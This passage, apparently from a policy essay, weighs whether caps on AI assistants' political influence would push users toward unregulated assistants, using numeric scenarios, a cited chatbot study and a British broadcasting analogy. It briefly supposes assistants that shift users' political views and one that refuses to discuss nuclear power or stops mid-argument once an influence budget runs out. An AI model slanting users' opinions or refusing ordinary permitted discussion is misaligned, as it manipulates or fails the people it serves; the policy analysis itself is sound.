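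A related objection is that caps would drive people to companies that ignore the caps. Suppose stricter caps reduce the five providers' combined shift in the mean from 0.8 points to 0.5, but also lead some users to take up an unregulated assistant that moves them by 5 points. The benefit disappears once these users make up 6% of the population. At 10%, the total shift is 1 point, which is larger than before the stricter caps.

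How many people would switch depends on what they notice. If an assistant refuses to discuss nuclear power or stops in the middle of an argument because an influence budget has run out, users may well switch. But if they never noticed a slant of 0.01 points, they have little reason to leave when the provider removes it. The objection is therefore stronger against strict caps on each user's total movement than against a limit on directional bias.

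Actors who ignore the rules also need an audience. When Chen and colleagues advertised their political chatbot, fewer than 1% of people who saw the advertisement had a real conversation with it. Popular assistants already have their users' attention, so limiting their bias could have a large effect even if many small sources remained unrestricted. British media rules have long been similarly uneven. Television channels must treat political controversies with due impartiality while newspapers may campaign for a party, but viewers did not abandon television news for newspapers.

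A determined campaign could still build its own popular assistant, or attract users by advertising that its answers have no limits. Nobody knows how many people would choose such an assistant. A provider could get a rough idea by giving randomly chosen users a version that complies with the proposed caps, then comparing how many people in each group still use the provider's assistant six months later.
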